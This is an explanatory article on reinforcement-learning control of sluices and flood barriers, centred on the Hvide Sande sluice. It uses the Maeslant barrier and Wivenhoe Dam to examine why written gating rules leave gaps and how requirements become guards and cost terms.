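# Learned Control of Infrastructure Gates: Why the Decision Rules Cannot Be Fully Specified, and How Operators Can Audit Them

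## How a learned controller decides when to open a gate

A gating decision is a choice to open, close or hold a gate, a valve, a breaker or an entry ramp. Water, power and traffic networks all run on such choices:

- A sluice lets river water out at low tide and keeps the sea from coming back in.
- A storm barrier shuts out high water. On the Wadden Sea coast, operators close the sluices when the sea stands higher than the streams behind them, as Kystdirektoratet's *Stormflodsbarrierer og sluser* describes (Kystdirektoratet is the Danish Coastal Authority).
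- A stormwater valve holds rain in a basin until the stream below has room for it.
- The signal on a motorway entry ramp holds cars back or lets them on.
- A breaker cuts a power line off from the grid or reconnects it.

A person can decide when to open a gate, or a small computer can apply a fixed rule written by an engineer, such as "open above this level, close below that one". A learned controller's mapping from measurements to actions comes from training, on recorded data or in a simulator, and nobody writes that mapping down. Engineers write the requirements and a cost function, whose value training makes as small as it can. Training determines the rest, such as what the gate does at 0.12 m of water in a light wind.

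### The sluice at Hvide Sande

Ringkøbing Fjord is a shallow basin of 290 km² on the west coast of Denmark. Streams flow into it, and a sluice with 14 gates, dating from 1931, connects it to the North Sea at the town of Hvide Sande. A lock for boats is close by. The gate chambers are identical, each 6.25 m wide, with the sill at −4.1 m (Kvistgaard and Grimstrup, 2019, *Danske erfaringer med sluserne på Vestkysten*). Heights are in metres relative to DVR90, the Danish national reference level.

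Six guards take turns operating the gates by mobile phone. Yde (2023), a former sluice master, describes a guard who is on site from 07:00 to 18:00 and on call for the rest of the day. The guards follow a "sluice practice" adopted by a committee of public bodies and local fishermen. The version in the committee's minutes, Kystdirektoratet's *Beslutningsreferat til sluseudvalgsmøde for Ringkøbing Fjord den 16. november 2022* (2023), combines numerical limits with conditions that require judgement. The fjord's water level should stay between 0.00 and +0.25 m, and in the lower part of that range in winter. Salinity should stay above 6‰ all year. The guards may let in sea water only when they can ensure good mixing, which the minutes do not define numerically.

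Yde reproduces an instruction, for a January with the fjord at +0.30 m, that illustrates how the guards fill the gaps. They are to let out as much water as possible and lower the fjord to between 0 and 10 cm, using 14 gates when the water runs out and 8 when it runs in. They may let water in if the wind is above 8 m/s or is forecast to exceed that within the next three days. *DCA*, Interreg North Sea's page for a European project to modernise the sluice, reports that the operating instructions leave a lot of room for interpretation. The project team sees an advantage in this, but it also makes the control logic harder to trace.

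In *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for these gates in simulation. They condensed the Coastal Authority's informal description into six requirements, three for safety (S) and three for performance (P).

| | Requirement | Number |
|---|---|---|
| S.1 | Keep the fjord's water level in the safe range | 0.00 to 0.25 m DVR90 |
| S.2 | Let sea water in only when the wind can mix it | Wind above 8 m/s; a single gate may stay open for fish in calmer weather |
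| S.3 | Keep the gates shut when the two water levels are far apart | Difference above 1 m |
| P.1 | Keep at least one gate open for fish as long as possible | When the levels are within 0.1 m of each other |
| P.2 | Move the gates as seldom as possible | A count, with no limit |
| P.3 | Keep boats waiting as briefly as possible, by shutting the gates when one comes in | Minutes, with no limit |

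S.1 exists because high water in the fjord floods property and low water dries out nesting sites. S.3 protects the gates, which might not withstand the force of a larger difference in water level. This matters in practice because the sea can rise far above normal. It rose 2.65 m above normal at Hvide Sande in late October 2026, according to *BILLEDSERIE* (2026), a picture report in the Danish newspaper B.T. P.3 exists because the current from open gates makes it hard for boats to reach the lock. A controller has to meet all the safety requirements before the performance requirements count, and the performance requirements conflict with each other. For example, closing the gates for a boat also keeps fish out.

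### State, action, policy and cost

The terms for training such a controller come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving a score. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) sets them out in the standard form, as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how an action changes the state, and a reward.

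The *state* is the information the controller has at a given moment: the fjord level, the sea level, which of the two is higher, the wind speed, and whether a boat is coming in. The *action* is one of three gate settings: none open, one open, or all 14 open. Guards also use other settings (Yde lists combinations of 6, 8, 10 and 12 gates), but Kristjansen and colleagues kept the three they describe as most common in current practice.

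The *policy* is a function $\sigma: S \to A$ that maps states to actions. The policy here is deterministic and memoryless, so the same readings always give the same action. Its inputs don't include the time or the direction of the tide, so if the other readings match, it treats a sea at 0.10 m and rising exactly like a sea at 0.10 m and falling.

The *cost* of a run is a weighted sum of four terms: the time the fjord spends outside the safe range, the squared waiting times of the boats, the number of changes in gate setting, and the time during which fish could have passed but every gate was shut. The researchers chose the weights. Most of the literature uses a reward instead, which is the cost with its sign reversed.

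An *episode* is one simulated run, in this case three days long. The controller acts every ten minutes, so it makes 432 decisions per episode. With three options each time, there are $3^{432}$ possible sequences, or roughly $10^{206}$, far too many to try them all.

*Q-learning* gets around this by scoring single choices instead of whole sequences. For each state $s$ and action $a$ it keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total cost from that moment to the end of the episode, supposing that the controller takes $a$ now and the best available actions afterwards. After every simulated step it corrects the estimate. In its textbook form, written for costs, the correction is

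$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,c + \min_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

where $c$ is the cost of the step, $s'$ is the state that followed, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one new experience moves the old estimate. Late consequences work their way backwards through this formula. Suppose the fjord overflows at hour 50. At first only the states just before hour 50 look expensive. In later episodes the states leading up to those become expensive too, until leaving the gates shut at hour 40 has a high cost attached to it. Once the estimates have settled, the policy is simply to take the action with the lowest $Q$ in every state.

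Water levels are continuous, so a table cannot list every possible state. UPPAAL STRATEGO, the software Kristjansen and colleagues used, instead divides the range of readings into cells during learning, a technique called partition refinement. It outputs the policy as a decision tree, a series of tests on the readings that ends in one of the three actions. The researchers ran 6,000 episodes per controller. They trained three controllers each time and kept the best, because learning occasionally gets stuck on a mediocre solution.

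### Training in a digital twin

These episodes run in a *digital twin*, a simulation of the Hvide Sande installation that engineers keep up to date with measurements. The learner improves by making mistakes, and mistakes with the real gates would affect the houses and wildlife around the fjord. The simulation contains a model of the water level, boats that arrive at random (eight hours apart on average), and timers for the terms of the cost function.

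The design calls for using the weather forecast to supply the sea level and wind. The forecast reaches three days ahead, so each episode lasts three days. Every six hours a new forecast arrives and learning restarts from the current situation, while the old policy stays in control until its replacement is ready. Training one controller took about 60 minutes, so even three in a row would fit between two forecasts. Because the policy can change up to four times a day, anyone reviewing why a gate opened needs to know which policy was in force at the time.

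The "forecast" in the experiments was much more accurate than a real one. Kristjansen and colleagues took the measured sea levels and wind speeds of 2018 and added random errors of at most 0.5 cm and 0.5 m/s. Even measurements at Hvide Sande have had larger errors. Nielsen (2023), in *The sluice model for Ringkøbing Fjord*, built a separate model of the sluice for the local municipality and could not get it to match the fjord's recorded levels. He found that the sea gauge was the cause, and had to shift its 2017 readings by about 15 cm for the first four months and by about 20 cm for six weeks in the autumn.

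### One ten-minute step

The twin computes the flow through the gates with an equation that the Coastal Authority itself uses as a coarse estimate:

$$Q_{gates} = K \cdot A \cdot \sqrt{|\Delta h|}$$

Here $Q$ is the flow in cubic metres per second, not the $Q$ of Q-learning. $A$ is the underwater area of the opening, and $\Delta h$ is the difference between the two levels. $K$ is a constant equal to 3.8 when water runs into the fjord and −3.5 when it runs out, so a negative flow means the fjord is draining.

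If all 14 gates are raised clear of the water on a January day, with the fjord at 0.20 m and the sea at −0.10 m, each opening is 6.25 m wide and 0.20 + 4.10 = 4.30 m deep. That gives an area of 26.9 m² per gate and 376 m² in total. The flow is −3.5 × 376 × √0.30, or about −721 m³/s, so about 433,000 m³ runs out to sea in ten minutes. Streams add 51,600 m³ in the same period, which the twin calculates by multiplying a base inflow of 3,558 m³ per minute by a factor for the month (1.45 in January). The net loss is 381,000 m³, which lowers the fjord's 290 km² surface by 1.3 mm.

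| Gates open | Flow out to sea | Change in fjord level after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m³/s | +0.18 mm |
| 1 | 52 m³/s | +0.07 mm |
| 14 | 721 m³/s | −1.31 mm |

A single decision hardly changes the fjord's level. With one gate open, the fjord keeps rising because the streams bring in more water than the gate lets out. At the 14-gate rate, lowering the fjord by 10 cm would take 76 decisions in a row, or nearly 13 hours. Nielsen's figures suggest that this is about right. He puts the sluice's capacity at around 1,000 m³/s and says that a fully open sluice can typically change the level by 10 cm in less than 24 hours. But the tide goes through a full cycle in a little over twelve hours, so the sea rarely stays low for that long. The controller's options lead to almost the same result over ten minutes and only differ noticeably over hours, which is why the cost covers three days.

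Kristjansen and colleagues list several weaknesses of the water model. It uses a monthly average for the inflow from the streams, so a January day with the gates shut raises the fjord in the twin by 2.6 cm. The largest daily inflow that Kvistgaard and Grimstrup report, 27 million m³, would raise it by 9 cm. The model also treats the surface of the fjord as flat, but a strong wind pushes the water to one end, and readings from different places can then differ by 70 cm, almost three times the width of the safe range. The guards work with the average of three gauges. The twin does not track salinity, apart from the wind rule in S.2.

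### The decision boundary

Two states that lie close together usually get the same action. The *decision boundary* is the set of states where that fails, where a small change in the inputs changes the chosen action. Put exactly, a state $s$ lies on the decision boundary of a policy $\sigma$ if every neighbourhood of $s$, however small, contains a state with a different action:

$$\partial\sigma = \{\, s \in S : \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ there is an } s' \in S \text{ with } \|s' - s\| < \varepsilon \text{ and } \sigma(s') \neq \sigma(s) \,\}$$

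The choice of units makes no difference here. Measuring the wind in knots changes the distances but leaves the set as it is.

The baseline controller, a set of hand-written rules that Kristjansen and colleagues drew up with the Coastal Authority for comparison, has the easiest boundary to draw. Consider a plot for a wind of 10 m/s and no boat, with the sea level on the horizontal axis and the fjord level on the vertical axis. The two levels are equal along the diagonal. Above it the fjord is higher and water would run out, while below it the sea is higher and water would run in. Two lines parallel to the diagonal, one a metre above it and one a metre below, form a strip. Outside this strip, S.3 applies and every gate is shut.

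Inside the strip and above the diagonal, the rules open all 14 gates if the fjord is above 0.00 m and shut them otherwise, so part of the boundary is a horizontal line at 0.00 m. Below the diagonal, they open all 14 gates if the fjord is under 0.25 m and shut them if it is over, which adds a horizontal line at 0.25 m. The diagonal is also part of the boundary, except where the fjord is between 0.00 and 0.25 m, because all 14 gates are open on both sides there.

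When the wind drops to 5 m/s, the rules allow only one open gate below the diagonal, for fish, instead of 14. The missing stretch of the diagonal becomes a boundary between 14 gates and one. If a boat arrives, every point on the plane changes to "shut" and the boundary disappears.

A drawing like this also shows what a bad sensor does. With the fjord at 0.20 m, the sea at 0.10 m and the same light wind, the rules drain the fjord through 14 gates. If the sea gauge reads 15 cm too high, the point moves sideways to 0.25 m, crosses the diagonal, and 13 of the gates shut.

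The researchers built the one-metre limit and the wind limit into the model as fixed conditions, so those parts of the learned controller's decision boundary stay the same. Training determines the rest. For instance, no requirement specifies the fjord level at which the gates should open ahead of a day of high water, and the level that results from training can change with the next forecast.

### Where learned controllers stood in 2025 and 2026

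Kristjansen and colleagues evaluated the fjord controller in simulation, using UPPAAL STRATEGO and three three-day stretches of 2018 data. Guards still operate the real gates. Interreg North Sea describes a first version as under development and leaves open whether the finished program will run the sluice on its own or advise the guards.

Other recent work on water gates has also been done only in simulation. In *Backstepping-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Wide-Range Saint-Venant Canal Regulation*, Wang and Qi (2026) trained controllers for the downstream gate of a simulated 11 km canal with the dimensions of the Sambre River. When the water started far from its target, the learned controllers brought it back, while a conventional controller designed from the flow equations did not.

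Learned control seems to be furthest along in cooling, where controllers set chilled-water valves or switch chillers on and off. The strongest candidate for a system in service is at a production data centre, where reinforcement learning from recorded data cut energy use by 14–21%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that figure second-hand, attributing it to Zhan and colleagues. Google's better-known 40% saving is a weaker example. The digital-twin paper mentions criticism that Google's claim lacks peer review and reproducibility, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning. The survey does count live experiments in two commercial buildings, but as field trials rather than a lasting rollout.

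*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control, describes another trial on real equipment, in which a learned controller ran a building's cooling for two months. It kept the temperature 68% closer to target than the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. The review also cites a count by Wang and Hong, now about six years old, which found that only 11% of studies of learned building control had tested a controller in a real building. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) still called practical use in homes "largely undemonstrated".

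*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that has moved beyond simulation but is not yet in service. It calculates valve positions for 104 units from live hotel data, but the system only logs its recommendations and never carries them out. The researchers say they have not yet established any effect on comfort or energy in a real building. They also note that the few earlier real deployments used policies trained offline and updated from the cloud, unlike a controller that relearns every six hours.

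*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a research factory. A learned controller switched two combined heat-and-power units, a boiler and a heat store, with the old rule-based controller ready to take over if temperatures left their limits. The learned controller ran stably but performed significantly worse than in simulation, even though the engineers had calibrated the simulator to within about 6% of measured energy use. Lademann and colleagues say most studies in their field are tested only in simulation. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues made a similar complaint about reinforcement learning in general in 2019, and attributed the problem to the gap between tidy research set-ups and poorly defined real systems.

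For entry ramps, the closest work that Wang and Qi cite was done on models of congested traffic, so it belongs with the simulation studies. It is hard to say whether learned controllers operate breakers on the public grid. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*, a project with the UK's AI Security Institute, starts from the observation that visibility is limited into where and how operators use AI in sectors such as energy and water. A learned controller could therefore be in service without any public record.

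## What engineers can write down as rules, and what they leave out

The hand-written baseline rules for Hvide Sande are complete in the sense that they give an action for every combination of water levels, wind and boat traffic. Nobody claims that they are the best way to run the gates, or that they contain everything a guard knows. When people say that engineers cannot fully specify a gating rule, they can mean three different things, only some of which are true.

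### Three meanings of "cannot fully specify"

For a controller with a fixed set of inputs, an engineer can in principle write a complete rule, so in that sense it is false that the rules "cannot be fully specified". Suppose an engineer divides the fjord level into 100 one-centimetre steps, the sea level into 400 steps and the wind into 30, and records whether a boat is coming in. That makes 100 × 400 × 30 × 2 = 2.4 million states. A table with one action per state would be a complete specification.

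Another meaning is that a complete rule would take too long to write. At ten seconds per row, filling in that table would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three working years. Adding salinity in 20 steps and the direction of the tide would raise that to more than 130 working years. Engineers avoid this by writing general rules that cover many rows at once, such as "shut every gate if the levels differ by more than a metre". They then have to check that each rule gives a good action in every row it covers. How much of this checking is worth doing depends on how serious a mistake would be.

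The third meaning is that a complete rule would make learning unnecessary, because engineers could program it into an ordinary computer. This is true of rules for actions, but engineers can also specify an outcome completely without knowing which actions produce it. The rules of chess, for example, define checkmate exactly but leave open how to reach it. Similarly, S.1 defines the fjord's safe range to the centimetre and leaves the gate settings to training.

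A trained controller also completely specifies its own behaviour. Many learned controllers use a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, in place of a decision tree. The weights and the code that runs them determine the action for every possible input. But engineers still lack a specification that people can read and check against what they want.

This can be put more exactly. Let $\Phi$ be the written requirements, $[\Phi]$ the set of all policies that satisfy them, and $A$ the set of policies that the owner would accept after seeing everything they do. The requirements are adequate if

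$$[\Phi] \subseteq A$$

The written rules don't have to single out one policy, as long as every policy that satisfies them is acceptable. The defensible version of the argument is that rules written at a price most owners would pay still allow some unacceptable policies, so $[\Phi]$ contains policies outside $A$.

### Why written rules have gaps

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of such gaps in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this "open texture" and gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and because they haven't imagined the toy car, they haven't decided how much quiet in the park they would give up for the child's enjoyment.

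*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies a related idea from economics to machines. Contracts have gaps because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter to the parties. Contracts still work because courts and shared norms supply the missing terms. A worker hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract never mentions vases, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to. The comparison is limited because much of contract theory concerns people who bargain or hide information, and a gate controller does neither. But the controller's rules also have gaps, which a guard would fill with judgement and the controller must handle with only its inputs and training.

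For gates, the argument has four premises, and there is a reasonable objection to each.

Engineers who write rules miss some situations. *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour of the Princess Marijke* (Groote and Volk, 2025) describes an example from a Dutch lock complex between the Rhine and the canal to Amsterdam. In an earlier project, engineers had written a list of requirements and used software to generate a controller that satisfied all of them. The list lacked at least one essential safety requirement, so the controller could start engines while the lock was in emergency mode. The engineers did not discover this in their simulations and learned of it only when Groote and Volk pointed it out.

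A default such as "in all other cases, shut the gates" makes the rules complete, but it is a good rule only where one position is always safe. A storm barrier that stays shut can hold back river water and flood the city from the land side. Unforeseen situations are also not a reason to train a controller, because a simulator contains only the situations that its engineers thought to include.

Aims conflict, as those for boats and fish do at Hvide Sande, and often nobody has agreed on the trade-off. Engineers usually rank the aims, as Kristjansen and colleagues did. Ranking works well when engineers know what each action will lead to, but with a weather forecast they rarely do. If keeping homes dry ranks above keeping a bridge open, a strict ranking would put the bridge under water today to avoid a 2% chance of flooded homes on Thursday, or even a 0.01% chance. Hardly anyone wants that, so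 somebody has to choose a minimum probability for acting, which the ranking doesn't provide.

Some important conditions have no sensor, such as how well sea water mixes in the fjord. More sensors would help, and sometimes a good design removes the need to measure. The Maeslant storm barrier in the Netherlands had to leave aquatic life undisturbed, a requirement with no numerical limit. Staying open almost all year does much to meet that requirement, without anyone having to measure the barrier's effect on aquatic life. A sluice that has to move with the tides can't stay open like this.

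Operators also know things that they have never written down. Asking them often works, but sometimes the interviewer finds that there is no rule to recover. A Dutch national standard requires the traffic lights at a lock entrance to turn red in an emergency. Groote and Volk asked experts whether the lights may go back to green while the emergency lasts. The experts replied only that the question was interesting and relevant. Groote and Volk concluded that nobody had settled how the locks should behave. However, they had only a few such discussions and avoided going into detail with the people who run the locks, for fear of publishing something confidential, so they may have missed an existing answer. If there is no answer, more interviews won't help, and somebody has to decide what the lights should do.

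### The Maeslant barrier

The Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam is the strongest candidate for a counterexample to this argument. Its two floating doors, each 210 m long and 22 m high, normally rest in docks on either side of the Nieuwe Waterweg, the shipping route to the port. In a storm they swing into the channel, fill with water and sink to the bottom. A computer system called BOS, the Dutch abbreviation for "decision and support system", decides when to close the barrier. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, and it acts without waiting for human approval.

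*Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact* (Waasdorp, 2025) gives the forecast levels that trigger a closure as 3.0 m above the Dutch reference level at Rotterdam and 2.9 m at Dordrecht. The timing depends on the flow of the Rhine. If it is below 6,000 m³/s, the barrier can close once the sea passes 2 m. If it is higher, BOS times the closure for when the tidal current turns, which leaves room behind the barrier for the river water.

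The designers took people out of this decision because people were too unreliable. *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999) reports that a person fails at a task of this complexity about once in a thousand times. The barrier had to be as reliable as a dike. The paper gives limits of $10^{-4}$ for the probability that BOS fails to close the barrier when necessary and $10^{-5}$ for the probability that it fails to open it on request. The limit for opening is stricter because high river water behind a closed barrier could destroy the barrier. A person's failure rate would be about ten times the limit for closing and a hundred times the limit for opening.

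*Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, a later account by Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, gives both limits as $10^{-5}$. It also reports that BOS has Safety Integrity Level 4, the highest level in IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems.

Chaudron and colleagues put the development effort at three years and about 25 person-years. A state willing to fund that much work can therefore have a hand-written rule that works without an operator. It helped that the decision is narrow. BOS carries out one test closure a year and an occasional real one, while a controller that acts every ten minutes makes 52,560 decisions a year. It also helped that the authorities had settled the conflict between the port and the city in advance by choosing a water level, since conflicting aims prevent a complete specification only until someone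 with authority makes such a choice.

#### What the specification left out

The BOS team used formal methods, describing parts of the system in mathematical languages with exact meanings. Writing these descriptions exposed many ambiguities, omissions and errors in the original prose specification. According to Chaudron and colleagues, the team found more errors this way than by checking the finished descriptions. The team produced 20,000 lines of formal specification and 450,000 lines of program code, but did not completely prove any line of the code correct.

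The formal specification also left out the rules that matter most here, those on when and how to operate the barrier. These rules are in a module called the BOS script and stayed in prose. Goorden and colleagues began to formalise them in 2022 for Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the barrier. The agency wanted this because its contractors no longer had enough people who understood the 1990s languages used in the old specification.

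Goorden and colleagues modelled only the parts of the script that suited their method. They wrote 19 component models, which describe what each part of the system can do, and 95 requirement models, which mostly state when BOS may give a command. Software used these models to compute a supervisor, a controller that blocks every command that would break a requirement. The computation took a couple of seconds and produced a system with about 8 million states. Writing the requirements was much harder, because the documents listed steps in order without explaining why the order mattered.

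For example, the script has BOS send a message to the harbour control centre, then raise the water in the docks so that the barrier's doors float, and then open the dock doors. One reason for this order was easy to find: the dock doors may open only once the water is high enough. For the harbour message, Goorden and colleagues first wrote the requirement as

$$\text{raise the water} \;\text{ needs }\; \text{message confirmed}$$

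This is a sensible reading of the document, and it is wrong. If nobody at the harbour replied, the barrier could never close. Experts on BOS explained that the system waits for a limited time, issues a warning and then carries on. The corrected requirement is

$$\text{raise the water} \;\text{ needs }\; \text{message confirmed} \,\lor\, \text{message sent}$$

where $\lor$ means "or". The documents also left unclear whether BOS may order the water down again before it has finished rising, and the researchers had to choose an answer. About 30 years after engineers wrote the specification, part of the intended rule was still only in the experts' heads.

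#### Checking the software that moves the doors

BOS gives the orders, and a second system, BESW, carries most of them out by running the pumps, valves and dock doors. Beers, Booy and colleagues translated BESW's design document, which contains 15,000 lines of low-level code, into a formal model with about 5,000 lines and around $5 \times 10^{14}$ states (*A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system*, 2025). They then used model checking, in which a program determines whether a property holds in every state the model can reach.

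They checked 40 properties, drawn from the design document and from conversations with experts. Of these, 36 held immediately and three held after changes. Experts had deliberately written one of those three incorrectly to test whether the method would detect the error. Another needed two more conditions. The original property was that the gates in the dock door open when the water in the dock is below −2.4 m. The version that holds adds that the ball joint, on which the barrier's door turns, must be in its lowered position, and that the gates must not be open already. The last of the 40 properties was false and could not be fixed by rewording, because it described a function that existed only in an earlier version of the specification.

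The modelling also exposed a fault in the design document, which Rijkswaterstaat treats as authoritative. When pumps break down, the design can switch on more pumps than the power supply allows. These results apply to the model, not the running software. Beers and colleagues reduced the water levels to a small set of values and did not cover every combination of broken pumps and valves. They also mention an earlier study of BOS that found discrepancies between one component's code and its formal specification.

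#### People as a backup

The barrier's designers removed people from its decisions, but it still depends on staff as a backup for when the machinery fails. By law, the whole installation, including motors and pumps, may fail to close at most once in 100 requests. According to Waasdorp, Rijkswaterstaat checks this by working out which combinations of faults would stop a closure, then lowering the calculated probability of failure wherever staff have a procedure for stepping in.

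Waasdorp also reports that outside experts could not verify this calculation. He estimates that events missing from it could raise the probability of failure tenfold or cut it by as much as half. His estimates rely partly on expert judgement, so they are better evidence of how uncertain the probability is than of its true value.

The Maeslant barrier therefore shows that people can write a gating rule good enough to run without an operator. It does not show that the barrier's written requirements were ever adequate in the sense of $[\Phi] \subseteq A$. The harbour rule is direct evidence that those requirements, taken literally, allowed a controller that no owner would accept.

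### Wivenhoe Dam and the meaning of a manual

At the Maeslant barrier, researchers could ask experts what a rule meant and get an answer. The flood engineers at Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, Australia, had drafted their own manual, but inquiries and lawsuits still took a decade to establish what the manual required.

The manual had much of what the previous examples lacked. It ranked preventing dam failure first, keeping urban areas dry second, and keeping the downstream bridges above water third. It listed the flow that would submerge each bridge and the largest flow the urban areas could take. The engineers had to choose among several release strategies based on how high they expected the lake to rise.

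Torrential rain fell in January 2011, and by the 11th the engineers had to release large volumes of water to save the dam. Large parts of Brisbane and Ipswich flooded. According to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019), these releases contributed between 39% and 51% of the peak flow at a gauge just above the city.

The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry (2012) found that the engineers had not complied with the manual and that the manual needed a thorough review. According to Claims Journal (2012), it found specifically that they had used the wrong release strategy in the days before the flood. The dam's owner, Seqwater, had rejected reports of a breach of the manual as "inaccurate and unfounded", according to Water Power Magazine. However, the state's Crime and Misconduct Commission, which later examined the engineers' conduct, noted that the inquiry had not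 criticised their eventual switch to Strategy W4, which was meant to protect the dam itself.

The owner of a flooded sports shop then sued on behalf of several thousand people. In a 2019 judgment of more than 1,500 pages, the trial judge found the engineers negligent and described their conduct as systemic failures to apply a manual they had written themselves. Two of the three defendants later settled. The third, Seqwater, appealed and won in the New South Wales Court of Appeal (*Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons*, 2021).

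The two courts agreed on some questions about the manual and disagreed on others:

| Question | Supreme Court of New South Wales, 2019 | New South Wales Court of Appeal, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the engineers have to use rain forecasts? | Yes | Yes |
| Did they have to choose a strategy as if no water would leave the dam? | Yes | No, they could take releases into account |
| Could they lower the lake below its normal full level during a flood event? | Yes | Yes, but they had no duty to |
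| Could they release large amounts early, on the basis of a predicted peak inflow? | Yes | Yes, but this was not the only reasonable reading |

The disagreement in the second row arises because the rule is circular. The strategy depends on how high the lake will rise, which depends on how much water the engineers release, which depends on the strategy. Suppose, for example, that the threshold were 69 m, and that the forecast rain would bring the lake to 69.5 m with the gates shut but only to 68.5 m with the releases already under way. The higher strategy would apply if the prediction assumed no releases, but not if it included them. The trial judge resolved the circularity by assuming no releases. Most of the findings of negligence for 6 to 9 January depended on this assumption, but the appeal judges held that the manual did not require it.

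The manual's ambiguity was one reason for the reversal. The appeal judges also applied the lower standard of care that Queensland law grants to public authorities. Under that standard, Seqwater was liable only if no such authority could properly have considered its conduct reasonable, and departing from the manual was not enough to prove that. So the ruling did not establish that the engineers had followed the manual throughout. The manual was clearer about forecasts, and both courts rejected Seqwater's argument that only rain already on the ground counted.

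The appeal judges asked whether the engineers had acted on a reading of the manual that was reasonably open to them, rather than looking for a single correct legal meaning. They did so because flood engineers had written the manual for other flood engineers and left room for professional judgement. This approach works for human readers with the same training, but a programmer who turned the manual into software would have to choose whether to include releases when predicting the lake level. A tester who assumed the other reading could then report a violation in a program that did exactly what its author intended.

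## Turning rules into a cost function

Engineers can build a written requirement into a training problem in two ways. They can make it a *guard*, a condition in the simulator that removes an action from the controller's options, or a term in the cost function, which leaves the action available but penalizes it. Kristjansen and colleagues used guards for two of the six fjord requirements and cost terms for the other four.

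### Guards and cost terms at Hvide Sande

| Requirement | Form | What the code checks or counts |
|---|---|---|
| S.1 Water level | Cost term, weight $10^6$ | Minutes outside the safe range |
| S.2 Wind | Guard | With the sea higher, the 14-gate option exists only at 8 m/s or more |
| S.3 Level difference | Guard | Above 1 m, every gate stays shut |
| P.1 Fish | Cost term, weight 1 | Minutes with every gate shut while the levels are within 0.1 m |
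| P.2 Wear | Cost term, weight 20 | Changes of gate setting |
| P.3 Boats | Cost term, weight 0.1 | Each boat's waiting time in minutes, squared |

Guards suit S.2 and S.3 because both rules concern only the current readings and the next action. The program checks them before the controller chooses, so the controller cannot break them at that moment, however it was trained. But the setting then stays in place for ten minutes, and the wind can drop during that time.

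S.1 doesn't fit this form. One decision changes the fjord's water level by about a millimetre, so an overflow at hour 50 results from hundreds of earlier decisions, none of which looks forbidden by itself. After a day of high seas, there may also be no action that keeps the level in range, because the streams continue to fill the fjord while the gates are shut.

The written requirements list S.1, S.2 and S.3 as equally binding, but splitting them into guards and cost terms gives some priority over others, because a guard always overrides a cost term. Suppose the fjord is at −0.01 m, the sea is higher and the wind is 7 m/s. Opening 14 gates would bring the fjord back into range soonest, but the guard allows at most one, however high the cost of staying out of range. The Coastal Authority may want this priority, but only the code specifies it.

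P.1 needed a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for something the owner cares about but can't measure directly. No equipment at the sluice detects fish, so the Coastal Authority judges migration by how long the gates are open. The cost term also uses opening time, and it counts an hour with one gate open the same as an hour with 14 open. It also counts an hour when no fish come the same as an hour at the height of a migration.

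Salinity has neither a guard nor a cost term. Measurements arrive once a week, which Kristjansen and colleagues considered too infrequent for a controller that relearns with every forecast. The wind guard gives salinity some protection, but the cost function would not penalize a policy that let it fall below the required 6‰.

### Exchange rates

The cost of a three-day run is

$$C = 10^6\, t_{out} + 0.1 \sum_i b_i^2 + 20\, n + t_{fish}$$

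where $t_{out}$ is the time outside the safe range, $b_i$ the wait of boat $i$, $n$ the number of gate changes and $t_{fish}$ the time of blocked fish passage, with all times in minutes. Dividing one weight by another gives an exchange rate. The table shows what one minute outside the range is worth at the weight used in the main experiment and at two lower ones.

| Weight on S.1 | In gate changes | In minutes of blocked fish passage | As the wait of a single boat |
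|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 (nearly two years) | 3,162 minutes (about 53 hours) |
| $10^3$ | 50 | 1,000 (about 17 hours) | 100 minutes |
| $10$ | ½ | 10 | 10 minutes |

A run has 432 decisions and lasts 4,320 minutes, so gate changes and blocked fish passage can add at most 432 × 20 + 4,320 = 12,960 to the cost function. At a weight of $10^6$, a single minute outside the range outweighs that total, and the cost function works almost like a strict ranking. At a weight of 10, two minutes outside the range add as much as one gate change. A controller could then reduce the total by letting the fjord overflow for a minute and a half to avoid a gate change.

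The other rates stay the same throughout. A gate change adds as much to the cost as 20 minutes of blocked fish passage, or one boat waiting 14 minutes. Waits are squared, so one long wait is worse than several short ones. One boat waiting 40 minutes adds 160, while four boats waiting 10 minutes each add 40 in total. The counter for gate changes goes up by one whether one gate moves or all 14 do, although the wear presumably differs.

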